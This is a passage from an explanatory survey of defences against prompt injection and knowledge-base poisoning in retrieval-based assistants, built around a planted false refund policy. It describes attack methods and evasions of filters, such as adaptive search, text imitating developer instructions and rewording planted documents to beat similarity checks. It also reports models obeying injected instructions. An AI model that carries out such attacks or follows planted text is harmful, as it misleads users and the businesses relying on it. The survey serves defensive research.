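Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out office tasks and encounters hostile text. The benchmark's fixed set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1%. The rate rose above 95% when they used an automated search that proposed new texts, measured how the defended assistant responded, and kept improving the more promising ones. Prompt sandwiching, a related defence that repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, did no better. A competition with more than 500 human participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

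One successful attack presented the hostile task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Emphasising the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the model carries out the hostile task as part of serving that request.

The version that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, so their result doesn't show how well encoding would resist attacks. Their search also received feedback from the assistant at every step. A customer who files a ticket usually sees at most a support agent's reply, which makes this kind of search slower, though the human participants also had limited feedback.

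### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Training goes further than marking because it changes the model. StruQ, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the developer's instructions and the data in separate parts of a prompt, marked by special tokens. It then trains the model on examples in which the data contains instructions and the correct response ignores them. The instruction hierarchy similarly trains a model to rank its sources, so that the developer's instructions override anything in a retrieved document.

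StruQ resembles a parameterised query more closely than spotlighting does, but it doesn't give the same guarantee. A database can't treat a parameter as a command, whereas a model only learns a tendency to respect the markers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model isn't guaranteed to respect the markers without training on that scheme.

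Even with the training, StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. The attacking program only had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. It could add text only to the data part of the prompt, and it usually succeeded by making that text resemble instructions from the developer. The model responded to the text's wording despite its position in the prompt. MetaSecAlign, a later defence from a group that included some of the same researchers, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the rate was 96% against the adaptive search.

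Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to the choice of training examples. Both defences were trained on attacks that their developers had prepared, and the resistance they gained didn't extend to new attacks. Image-recognition researchers had met the same problem years earlier. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training worked for them, but even this protected mainly against the kinds of attack used.

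OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained through self-play to act as an attacker. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses in its models before release, then trains them to withstand the attacks it finds while still completing their legitimate tasks.

### How often current models obey

The results are much better than those of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from the company's own automated attacker, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, which covered coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

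The outside test is more informative because OpenAI had trained Astra against the same family of attackers it used in its internal test. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give at most about 3% over 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan estimated. Different scenarios may explain some of the gap, but we would also expect a gap if training protects best against the kinds of attack it includes.

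Anthropic reports lower rates. On Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder, the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. The two companies may not have used the same selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so it is safer to compare each model with its predecessor than with the other company's model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Smaller models, which companies often choose for high volumes of simple questions, have also improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at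 ignoring hidden commands*, reports such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate after 100 would be 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%. The lower reported rate suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack, while attacks on others almost always fail. A customer can file several tickets, and a malicious ticket can succeed any time a search returns it, so the single-attempt rate understates the company's risk.

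A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on where it operates and how the instructions reach it. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted instructions typed by the user better than those that arrived through tools and outside content, which includes retrieved chunks.

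Some published attack success rates reflect both the model and the filters that its developer runs around it. In Anthropic's browser tests with an adaptive attacker, the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. A business building its own assistant on such a model should therefore check which configuration a rate describes.

Gray Swan's test for OpenAI counted harmful actions, such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. If the company's assistant only answers questions, a ticket can't make it do most of these things. But the test doesn't measure what happens when a document is simply wrong, as with the customer's 90-day refund claim.

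## What can be caught before a document is indexed?

Checks on a file's form can't catch a false claim in plain text, so other ingestion filters look for indirect signs that somebody planted a document, such as odd wording or unusual similarity to other documents. Each filter depends on an assumption about how attackers write, and an attacker who knows the assumption can often evade the filter by writing differently.

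Ingestion is a convenient place for a filter because the pipeline checks each document once instead of for every question, and a slow check doesn't keep users waiting. But the filter runs before any question is asked, so it can't check a document against the question an attacker wants it to influence.

### Odd wording and explicit instructions

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

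perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ)),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity filter rejects any text above a threshold, on the assumption that planted text reads like gibberish.

A perplexity filter can catch planted text that a program has assembled token by token to reach a chosen point in embedding space. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured a median perplexity of about 32,000 for such texts, and a filter set to reject 1% of legitimate documents caught all of them. When they wrote the planted texts as ordinary sentences, the median was 33, compared with 41 for the legitimate corpus, and the filter caught none. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, ran a similar filter on the original PoisonedRAG texts, which a language model had written, and it missed every one.

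Perplexity is also an average, so a short run of nonsense can go unnoticed in a long document. Suppose a ticket has 285 ordinary tokens with an average log-probability of −3.5, which gives a perplexity of 33. Adding 15 strange tokens with a log-probability of −10 each raises the perplexity only to 46. Chang and colleagues needed about that many tokens in the harder collections. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that padding planted text with genuine prose defeats the filter.

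Injection classifiers are trained detectors that assume a planted document contains an instruction, so they have little to detect in a false refund period.

Other filters use simpler features of the text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines an ingestion guard built from several of these with two later checks. Together, the three reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1% on the full Natural Questions corpus. But when the researchers removed the target question from the start of each planted document and added a plausible title, all 500 documents they tested got past the guard.

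PoisonedRAG's published code puts the exact target question at the start of every poisoned text, which makes the texts unusually easy to detect. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used texts built this way, and another five used texts with a telltale length or repetition. Attackers don't need the copied question, since the retriever still returned 93% of the texts when Kumar and Sahaym deleted it. Some of the high detection rates in this literature therefore probably reflect how researchers built their test attacks.

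### Documents that resemble one another

An attacker who plants five documents about one question tends to produce similar ones, because each has to match the question and support the same answer. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a filter that looks for such groups. The filter embeds every document and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. It keeps only the links whose similarity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, then flags any group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another. Five planted tickets claiming a 90-day refund could form such a group even though none contains an instruction.

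Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with two injection classifiers, Meta's PromptGuard and an academic detector called DataSentinel, on six public collections, each with between 5,183 and 5.4 million documents. The table shows averages over the six collections.

| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest documents wrongly flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.6–1.9% |
| **Planted documents missed, by attack** | | | |
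| Plain instruction | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to disregard other text | 0.0% | 30.6% | 0.3% |
| False notice that the task is complete | 0.1% | 25.8% | 0.8% |
| The last two combined | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixed attack | 0.0% | 29.8% | 2.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown to attacker | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known to attacker | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| GASLITEing (passages aimed at several questions) | 3.8% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
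| Phantom (passages that certain questions trigger) | 29.4% | 99.2% | 16.5% |

PromptGuard caught nearly all the explicit instructions but would have removed more than a quarter of the legitimate documents. DataSentinel removed few legitimate documents but missed almost every PoisonedRAG text. CleanBase did better overall, but its results varied widely between collections. When the attacker knew the retriever, CleanBase missed 0.2% of PoisonedRAG's texts in one collection and 72.6% in Natural Questions. In Natural Questions, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 91% to 73%.

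On Natural Questions, CleanBase would delete about 48,000 legitimate documents (a false-positive rate of 1.8%) to catch some 450 of 500 planted ones. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the collections contain repeated information, and ordinary questions did get equally good answers after the deletions. They also wrote questions about documents that the detectors had wrongly flagged. After CleanBase's deletions, the retriever found the right document for 85% of these questions, down from 94%.

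That second test probably understates the loss. The sample pooled the errors of all three detectors, and PromptGuard made about 15 times as many as CleanBase, so CleanBase had kept most of the sampled documents. On the two collections where PromptGuard made the fewest errors, the rate fell from 95% to 81% and from 100% to 78%, though the second drop is based on very few questions.

CleanBase may suit a company's corpus less well than these collections. A company wiki might have separate refund pages for monthly, annual and student plans, identical except for one number. CleanBase could flag all three, and no other page would contain those numbers. *GuardRAG* (2026), which describes a filter that looks for groups of similar chunks among those retrieved, acknowledges the same difficulty with closely related honest documents.

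Attackers can also make their documents less alike. When Jin and colleagues had a language model reword the PoisonedRAG texts, CleanBase missed 20% of them on average. When they optimised the texts against CleanBase, it missed 96%. Both changes weakened the attack somewhat, but the optimised attack still succeeded 37% of the time with CleanBase in place. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports that documents produced by a mix of attack methods are also hard to detect by similarity.

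CleanBase's own mathematics shows why. Let p be the chance, which the attacker controls, that two documents planted for the same question are similar enough to stay linked. A group of three needs three such links, so the paper's guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate is at least 1 − p³. That is 27% of planted documents when p = 0.9 and 87.5% when p = 0.5. An attacker can also avoid CleanBase altogether by planting only one or two documents per question, which *DenialRAG* (2026) notes can be enough.

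### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, ten of them planted, and a filter catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false alarms. The chance that a flagged document is really planted is

10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

At two minutes per document, finding the ten would take more than 330 hours. The false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real. DataSentinel's 0.4%, the lowest rate in the table, would still produce about 4,000 false alarms.

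A filter's usefulness therefore depends heavily on its false-positive rate at its operating threshold. Twelve of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined don't report that rate.

The same filter is more practical for new tickets. If the company receives 300 a day, a 1% false-positive rate means about three false alarms, which a support agent can read quickly. Nearly all the alarms will still be false, so the agent has to keep reading carefully even after months of finding nothing.

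### Documents that match too many questions

In any large index, a few documents, called hubs, turn up in the results of far more searches than the rest. An attacker can build a hub to get a single text into the answers to many unrelated questions. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, cite an image-search experiment in which one planted item, prepared with 100 queries, became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries. Their tool, developed mainly at Cisco, runs sample queries against an index and counts how often each item appears. It caught 90% of planted hubs when it flagged 0.2% of the items, and all of them at 0.4%. But it scans documents already in the index, so a planted hub can affect answers until the next scan.

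Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, moved the test to ingestion. Their gate keeps M reference queries and records τⱼ, the similarity of the tenth-best document for query qⱼ. A new document d enters that query's top ten if it scores higher. The gate calculates the share of reference queries for which this happens:

h(d) = (number of queries with cos(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / M.

The gate quarantines a document if it matches too large a share of the reference queries. With 5,571 reference queries and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, matching about four was enough to trigger quarantine. The gate caught every broad hub the researchers built directly as an embedding, and an average of 91% of those they turned into actual text. It added about 3% to ingestion time.

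The gate quarantined only 1.1% of legitimate overview pages and 1.2% of random documents, but 86% of natural hubs, the legitimate documents that searches already return most often. In the company's corpus, these might include the general FAQ page. The calculation can't distinguish a popular page from a planted one because both match many questions.

The gate is designed for attackers who want to influence the answers to many questions. A customer who wants to influence only answers about refunds doesn't need a hub, and the paper leaves attacks on a single question out of scope.

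### Ten ordinary documents

In August, Pathak and Sharma attacked their own gate, using a corpus of 100,000 documents on finance and medicine and a system that passed ten chunks to the model. For each target question, they planted ten documents that were close to that question but to few of the reference queries. By the gate's measure, each resembled an ordinary document on a narrow subject.

The planted documents filled an average of 9.96 of the ten places, and 9.9 when the researchers repeated the test on a live search index. As with PoisonedRAG, a larger corpus would offer little protection. The researchers then wrote the documents as fluent text and connected the index to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and for none of them without the planted documents.

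The planted claim was a meaningless code that the documents presented as the correct answer. Neither the model's training nor any genuine chunk contradicted it, so the 88% may not apply to false claims about facts the model was trained on. A company's refund period is closer to the meaningless code, since it is unlikely to have been in the training data.

A filter that examines documents together can do better than the gate. Pathak and Sharma first measured how alike the documents in a batch were, which caught every attack that used very similar documents. Making the documents slightly less alike avoided this check. A second check, for documents that match the same reference queries, reduced the attack from ten places to 4.5. Stricter thresholds didn't reduce it further at any false-positive rate up to 10%. On a second corpus, of general web text, the attack kept 7.8 places.

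They then trained a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches, using every feature they could calculate from the embeddings and reference queries. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 4.2% of the attacks.

### Why a better classifier may not help

Pathak and Sharma also derive a limit for any filter that uses only this information. Let A be the probability distribution of attackers' batches, B that of honest batches, and F the set of batches a filter flags. The filter's recall, the share of attacks it catches, is A(F), the probability that an attack batch falls in F. Its false-positive rate is B(F).

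The statistical distance between A and B, known as total variation, is the largest difference in probability that any set can produce:

TV(A, B) = max |A(F) − B(F)|, over all possible sets F.

The filter's own set can't produce a larger difference than the maximum, so A(F) − B(F) ≤ TV(A, B). Moving B(F) to the other side gives

recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV(A, B).

For example, suppose a filter can observe only whether a batch is tightly clustered, and 60% of attacks and 50% of honest batches are. The distance between A and B is then 0.1. If the filter flags every tight batch, it catches 60% of attacks, but its false-positive rate is 50%. It could lower that rate to 1% by flagging one tight batch in 50 at random, but it would then catch only 1.2% of attacks. The attacker can also choose how far to spread the documents so that A is as close as possible to B.

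The inequality is a standard result and holds for any two distributions. Only experiments can support the strong claim that the distance is close to zero here. A classifier's failure to separate the batches is evidence for this claim, but another classifier might find a difference that the first one missed.

The result depends even more on the choice of honest batches. The classifier perfectly distinguished the attacks from real batches in the corpus, including those on niche topics. Its accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers placed the honest batches in the same thinly covered regions of embedding space as the attacks. They consider this the fair comparison because honest uploads on a new, narrow subject would also fall in those regions.

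A filter's effectiveness depends largely on how often honest users do this. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the matched honest batches and 1% of honest batches overall, which suggests that matched batches made up roughly a quarter of the honest total. If they made up only 1%, a filter could flag every batch in those regions, catch nearly all of these attacks and still have a false-positive rate of about 1%. A company with a settled range of products might have this few matched batches, but one that often launches new products probably wouldn't.

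The proof is also narrower than the abstract's phrase "every ingestion-time filter" suggests. It applies only to filters that use embeddings and reference queries, not to those that examine the wording or check who wrote the document. A perplexity filter failed in a separate test. A human reviewer would probably have been suspicious of ten documents that all repeated the same meaningless code.

### Watching what people ask

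Pathak and Sharma also built a detector that runs after ingestion and uses the questions people ask. It flags a question if recently added documents dominate its results and are retrieved for few other questions. The rationale is that legitimate new documents will soon be retrieved for various questions, while planted ones will be retrieved only for the question they target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, the detector caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

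The jump from 4.2% to 100% shows how much the extra information helps, but the detector relies on assumptions, including that several people will soon ask about honest new material. If the company adds a page on parental leave for adoptive parents and only one employee consults it all year, the detector could flag that employee's question as an attack. In the test, 714 ordinary questions retrieved the honest new material, or about 2.4 per upload if evenly spread, so fairly light demand was enough, but a page with only one reader has even less.

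The detector also assumes that few people ask about the attacker's subject. That holds for an attack on an obscure question, but support agents ask about refunds every day in many different ways. Planted tickets about refunds would turn up for many of these questions and look like useful new material. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge this weakness and add that an attacker could spread the documents over several popular questions, wait until the documents no longer count as recent, or submit fake questions to create demand. They tested none of these evasions, so the 100% result applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the detector.

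It also requires a log of employees' questions, which can itself be sensitive. It is a useful addition to an ingestion filter, but it can't keep the documents out of the index because it can't act until somebody asks the target question.

### Using a document's origin

Checking provenance avoids this limit because it uses information that embeddings don't contain. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a strict provenance check on an assistant for UK building regulations. The system had a list of official documents with a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Without defences, five planted passages per question made the assistant give the attacker's figure for 33 of 150 provisions. A filter then withheld every passage from documents outside the list, with no measurable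 loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

Such a filter treats a genuine amendment like a forgery until somebody registers it, because it doesn't judge content. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, the answers stayed accurate only because the defence had a gap. The system had built a graph of short descriptions from all its documents without recording where each description came from. The amendment's wording reached the prompt through these descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and planted text could take the same route. Anything the pipeline derives from a document, such as the company's weekly summary of tickets, should therefore keep that document's provenance. He recommends indexing documents, including official amendments, only after they have been admitted through an authenticated and logged process.

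Publishers can also sign their documents digitally, which lets the pipeline verify who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. This would prevent a compromised connector from being used to forge a page in the publisher's name, as long as the connector doesn't hold the signing key. The false refund page from the engineer with a grudge would still pass the check, because its signature would be genuine.

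Accepting only trusted sources would mean excluding the company's support tickets. In their June paper, Pathak and Sharma calculate that rejecting every untrusted source would keep the false-positive rate to 1% only if at least 99% of honest sources were already trusted. Scoring each source by its record is more flexible, but an attacker can open new accounts. Kumar and Sahaym note that their version relies on the login system to prevent fake accounts. In their tests, a document's source always revealed whether the document was planted, so they don't count the results as evidence that source scores detect poisoning.

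Review before publication can catch a false claim, because a reviewer may know the true refund period. The company could require a second employee to approve changes to wiki pages on prices, refunds and security, and allow changes to other pages without approval. This would also catch the engineer's edit, unless the reviewer is careless or working with the engineer. Reviewing every ticket for accuracy would take far more work, and customers often make honest mistakes.

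Quarantine keeps a document out of search results while reviewers and slower checks examine it. The pipeline retains the document and can admit it later. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026) distinguishes quarantine from refusing a new document and from revoking one already in the index. The same paper points out that a gate's decision about a document can change even if the document's text doesn't, because the reference queries and competing documents change. The pipeline should therefore repeat the check periodically.

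Holding tickets for a week would also let a filter compare all of that week's arrivals. An attacker can respond by uploading the documents slowly or from several accounts. Large systems often divide an index among several machines. Pathak and Sharma found that a group check fails if each machine receives only one of the planted documents, so the comparison has to cover the whole system.

The company can also index a ticket but limit which searches can return it. The ticket could be available when an agent works on that customer's case, but not when somebody asks about refund policy. For policy questions, the assistant would search only reviewed wiki pages. This stops the customer's 90-day claim from influencing other customers' refunds, even if no filter recognises it as false.

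When a question needs both kinds of source, the system could allow at most two customer-written chunks among the ten it passes to the model. An attacker who planted ten tickets would then get at most two places, however many accounts they opened. The limit would also help methods that vote across chunks, which work only if planted chunks are a minority. The system would have to lift the limit for questions such as why customers are cancelling, because the answer is in the tickets.

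## What can be caught between retrieval and the answer?

After retrieval, a defence can compare the few returned chunks with each other or test how each affects the answer. But the user is now waiting, and every extra call to the language model adds delay and cost.

Some defences change the ranking to keep planted text out of the top-k. Others are meant to limit its effect on the answer if it is retrieved anyway.

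### Changing the ranking

An attacker can add text to a document on an unrelated subject so that the retriever selects it for a target question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences that try to cancel the effect of the added text.

RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment's embedding is usually close to that of the whole document. At ingestion, it cuts each document into, say, five fragments and embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings in every group of three and stores each of the ten averages in a separate index. For each question, the system searches all ten indexes and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

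Suppose a ticket about a broken printer has planted text in two of its five fragments. Of the ten possible groups of three fragments, one contains no planted fragments, six contain one, and three contain both. If two honest fragments are enough to dilute one planted fragment, the ticket ranks highly in only three of the ten indexes. With three planted fragments, seven groups would contain at least two, so the ticket would win the vote.

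When somebody asks a question, RAGMask retrieves more candidates than it needs. It hides a few tokens at a time in each candidate and measures how much the candidate's similarity to the question falls. If hiding some tokens causes a large drop, RAGMask removes them. It then ranks the candidates again by their remaining text.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on Natural Questions and on a financial collection of 57,638 documents. For each of 512 questions, they took three unrelated documents and added text to make them retrievable. When the added text was a copy of the question, the open retriever Contriever returned at least one of these documents for 78% of the Natural Questions queries. RAGPart reduced this to 3% and RAGMask to 4%. These figures measure only retrieval, not the answers a model then wrote.

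Neither method needs extra calls to the language model, but both make legitimate documents harder to find. Without a defence, Contriever found at least one relevant document for 78% of the questions. That fell to 54% with RAGPart and 69% with RAGMask. A looser threshold in RAGMask avoids this loss but weakens the defence. On the financial collection, one looser setting kept retrieval of legitimate documents at its original 74%. However, a stronger attack succeeded 49% of the time at that setting, compared with 7% at a strict one.

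Neither method would stop the customer's ticket mentioning a 90-day refund period if the whole ticket were about refunds, because it would contain no foreign text to dilute or remove. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A retriever measures what a text is about, so it can't tell a true statement on a subject from a false one. They also argue that an attacker would struggle to write text that survives the averaging, but they didn't test an attacker who tried.

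Hybrid search, the common mix of embeddings and keyword matching, is easier to adopt. The keyword score usually comes from a formula called BM25, which rewards exact matches with the question's rarer words:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score.

Text that a program has tuned to lie near a question in embedding space may share few words with the question, so its keyword score should be low. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The attack needed two planted documents to appear together in the top five results. Both appeared in 19 of 50 attacks when the system used embedding search alone, but never when it used hybrid search, which combines embedding and keyword scores, with the weight α set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

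Thornton then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. When the planted documents targeted both scores, both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials, though these trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents. The abstract compares a success rate of 20 to 44% for this attack with 38% for embedding search alone, but the 38% counts every attack in which both documents appeared, while the 20 to 44% counts only those whose documents also rarely appeared for harmless questions. By that stricter measure, the original attack on embedding search succeeded only 6% of the time.

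How well the defence worked also depended on the corpus. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search returned both planted documents in all 25 trials, even though the attacker had targeted only the embedding score. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for most harmless questions, but a company would probably consider an attack successful if its assistant repeated the planted text to everyone.

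Hybrid search is a useful defense against strings of meaningless tokens, and it adds no model calls. It should help much less against the simplest attack, in which the planted text repeats the user's question, because the repeated question also matches on keywords.

### Leaving out one chunk at a time

If a planted chunk has changed the answer, removing it should change the answer back. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use this to look for the responsible chunk before the user sees anything. The model first answers from all five chunks, then five more times with a different chunk missing each time. Each chunk i receives a score:

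Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ).

sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without chunk i, so the first part is large if removing the chunk changes the answer's meaning. ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the chunk is removed. The system discards the chunk with the highest score and returns the answer it already produced without that chunk. The whole process takes six model calls.

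Kumar and colleagues tested the defence on a corpus of 1,000 samples, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. To create the poisoned samples, they had a language model rewrite genuine Natural Questions documents to include false facts, contradictions or bad reasoning. With 10% of the samples poisoned, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time without the defence. It never succeeded in the defended runs, at either 10% or 30% poisoning.

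The zeros are limited evidence for the defence, because the undefended attack succeeded at most 10.1% of the time in any condition, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked. No question had more than one poisoned chunk in its results, and no attacker adapted to the defence. The retriever was also weak, finding the right document for only about a quarter of the questions. The result shows that the method can stop isolated, fairly weak attacks, but the researchers have not yet tested it against PoisonedRAG's five texts per question, which would be a much harder test.

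Two planted chunks with the same claim would probably defeat the method. If both give the refund period as 90 days, removing either leaves the other in the prompt and the answer stays the same. Kumar and colleagues propose removing chunks one after another until the planted ones are exposed, but they haven't measured this. It would work only if the early rounds removed planted chunks, and neither planted chunk has a high score while the other is present.

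The company's refund question is difficult even with one planted chunk. "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days" differ by one digit, so their embeddings are likely to be close, and the score may barely change. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example of a date that is wrong by one year.

The score can also be high for a legitimate chunk. If only one wiki page gives the refund period, removing that page changes the answer more than removing any other chunk, so the system may discard the page. The uncertainty term is meant to prevent this, on the theory that removing a planted chunk reduces the model's uncertainty and removing a correct one doesn't. The researchers haven't yet tested the two parts of the score separately, so it isn't clear how well the uncertainty term works.

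### Answering from each chunk separately

RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) prevents a planted chunk from influencing how the model reads the others. The model answers the question from each chunk separately, and a program then combines the answers. The principle can be illustrated by a simple vote, although RobustRAG combines keywords or next-token predictions.

Suppose the system retrieves five chunks about refunds, and every genuine one gives the period as 30 days. Each chunk counts as one vote, whatever instructions or arguments it contains. If two of the chunks are planted and give 90 days, 30 days still wins three to two, but if three are planted, 90 days wins by the same margin.

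This limit makes a certificate possible, meaning a proof that no attack of a certain size can change the answer. Let a be the votes for the leading answer, b the votes for the runner-up, and t the largest number of chunks the attacker can control. Replacing t chunks can take at most t votes from the leader and give at most t to the runner-up. The answer can't change if a − t > b + t, which is the same as

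a − b > 2t.

Five honest chunks that all agree give a margin of five. That is more than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3, so the certificate covers two planted chunks but not three.

For a particular question, the certificate guarantees that an attacker who controls at most t of the retrieved chunks can't change the winning answer, whatever those chunks contain and however well the attacker knows the defence. No other defence in this section offers as strong a guarantee. But the answer is only the one that the chunks the attacker doesn't control would have produced, and it may still be false.

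The certificate can easily be empty, because retrieved chunks often don't contain the answer and a chunk that produces "I don't know" isn't counted in the vote. If only two of the five honest chunks state the refund period, the margin is two, which isn't greater than 2 × 1, so the certificate doesn't cover even one planted chunk. The system also has to calculate the margin from the votes it sees. If two planted chunks lose by three to two, the correct answer wins, but the system can't certify it because the margin is only one.

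The certificate also gives no guarantee if the attacker controls more than t chunks, and the vote doesn't reveal when this has happened. In Pathak and Sharma's attack, planted documents filled nearly all ten places, so the false answer would win a vote among those chunks almost unanimously. The earlier limit of two customer-written chunks per prompt would let the company assume that t is at most two, provided nobody has planted text in the other sources.

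ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) extends the idea to sources of unequal quality. It looks for contradictions among the chunks and keeps a large consistent group, favoring more reliable sources. Its guarantee also holds only while the number of planted chunks is limited.

*GuardRAG* compares both methods using PoisonedRAG's texts and ten retrieved chunks per question. The table shows attack success rates on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from more than one document.

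| | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32% | 30% | 74% | 77% |
| RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 18% | 48% |

RobustRAG failed on about a third of the questions when three of the ten chunks were planted, even though the other seven should have outvoted them. Probably few of those seven answered the question on their own. With five planted chunks, ReliabilityRAG did worse than using no defence when GPT-4o wrote the answers.

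Reading each chunk alone also makes some legitimate questions impossible to answer. One wiki page might list refund periods by plan, and another might explain which plan a customer has, so finding that customer's refund period requires both. *ShieldRAG* reports that, in tests without any attack, RobustRAG reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 81% to 43%. On Natural Questions, where one document is more often enough, accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. RobustRAG needed 11 model calls per question and took 3.4 times as long as an undefended system.

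### Filtering the retrieved set

A filter can instead remove suspicious chunks and let the model read the rest together. *GuardRAG* applies CleanBase's search for similar documents to the results for a single question. In 896 of the 900 cases examined, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the legitimate ones.

The system retrieves ten chunks instead of five, deletes near-identical copies, and groups the rest by the distances between their embeddings. It sets the grouping threshold separately for each question, since results are more alike on some subjects than on others. Each group of at least three chunks then receives a suspicion score:

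relevance to the question × log(number of chunks + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre.

The filter deletes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from what remains. The filtering adds no model calls. With five PoisonedRAG texts per question, the average attack success rate across six language models was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO.

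The researchers also tested an attacker who knew the defence, wrote 15 candidate texts per question, and used feedback from the filter to choose five that were less alike. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, this attack succeeded 77% of the time without the filter and 23% with it. The filter therefore still helps against an informed attacker but, like CleanBase, it can't catch an attack that plants only one or two texts.

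This filter conflicts with voting because it treats close agreement among chunks as a sign that somebody planted them, whereas a vote treats agreement as a sign that they are right. If three wiki pages give the refund period in similar words and one ticket gives a false one, the filter could delete the three pages and leave the ticket. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to a corpus without any attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker might plant paraphrases of the true policy so that the filter removes it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

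TRACE can also mistake agreement among honest passages for an attack. The method, introduced by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for the attacker's answer inside the chunks. It calculates which words in each chunk would most influence the model to begin an answer, then raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several chunks. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks with five planted documents per question and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the same answer. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that rent a model through an API usually don't have.

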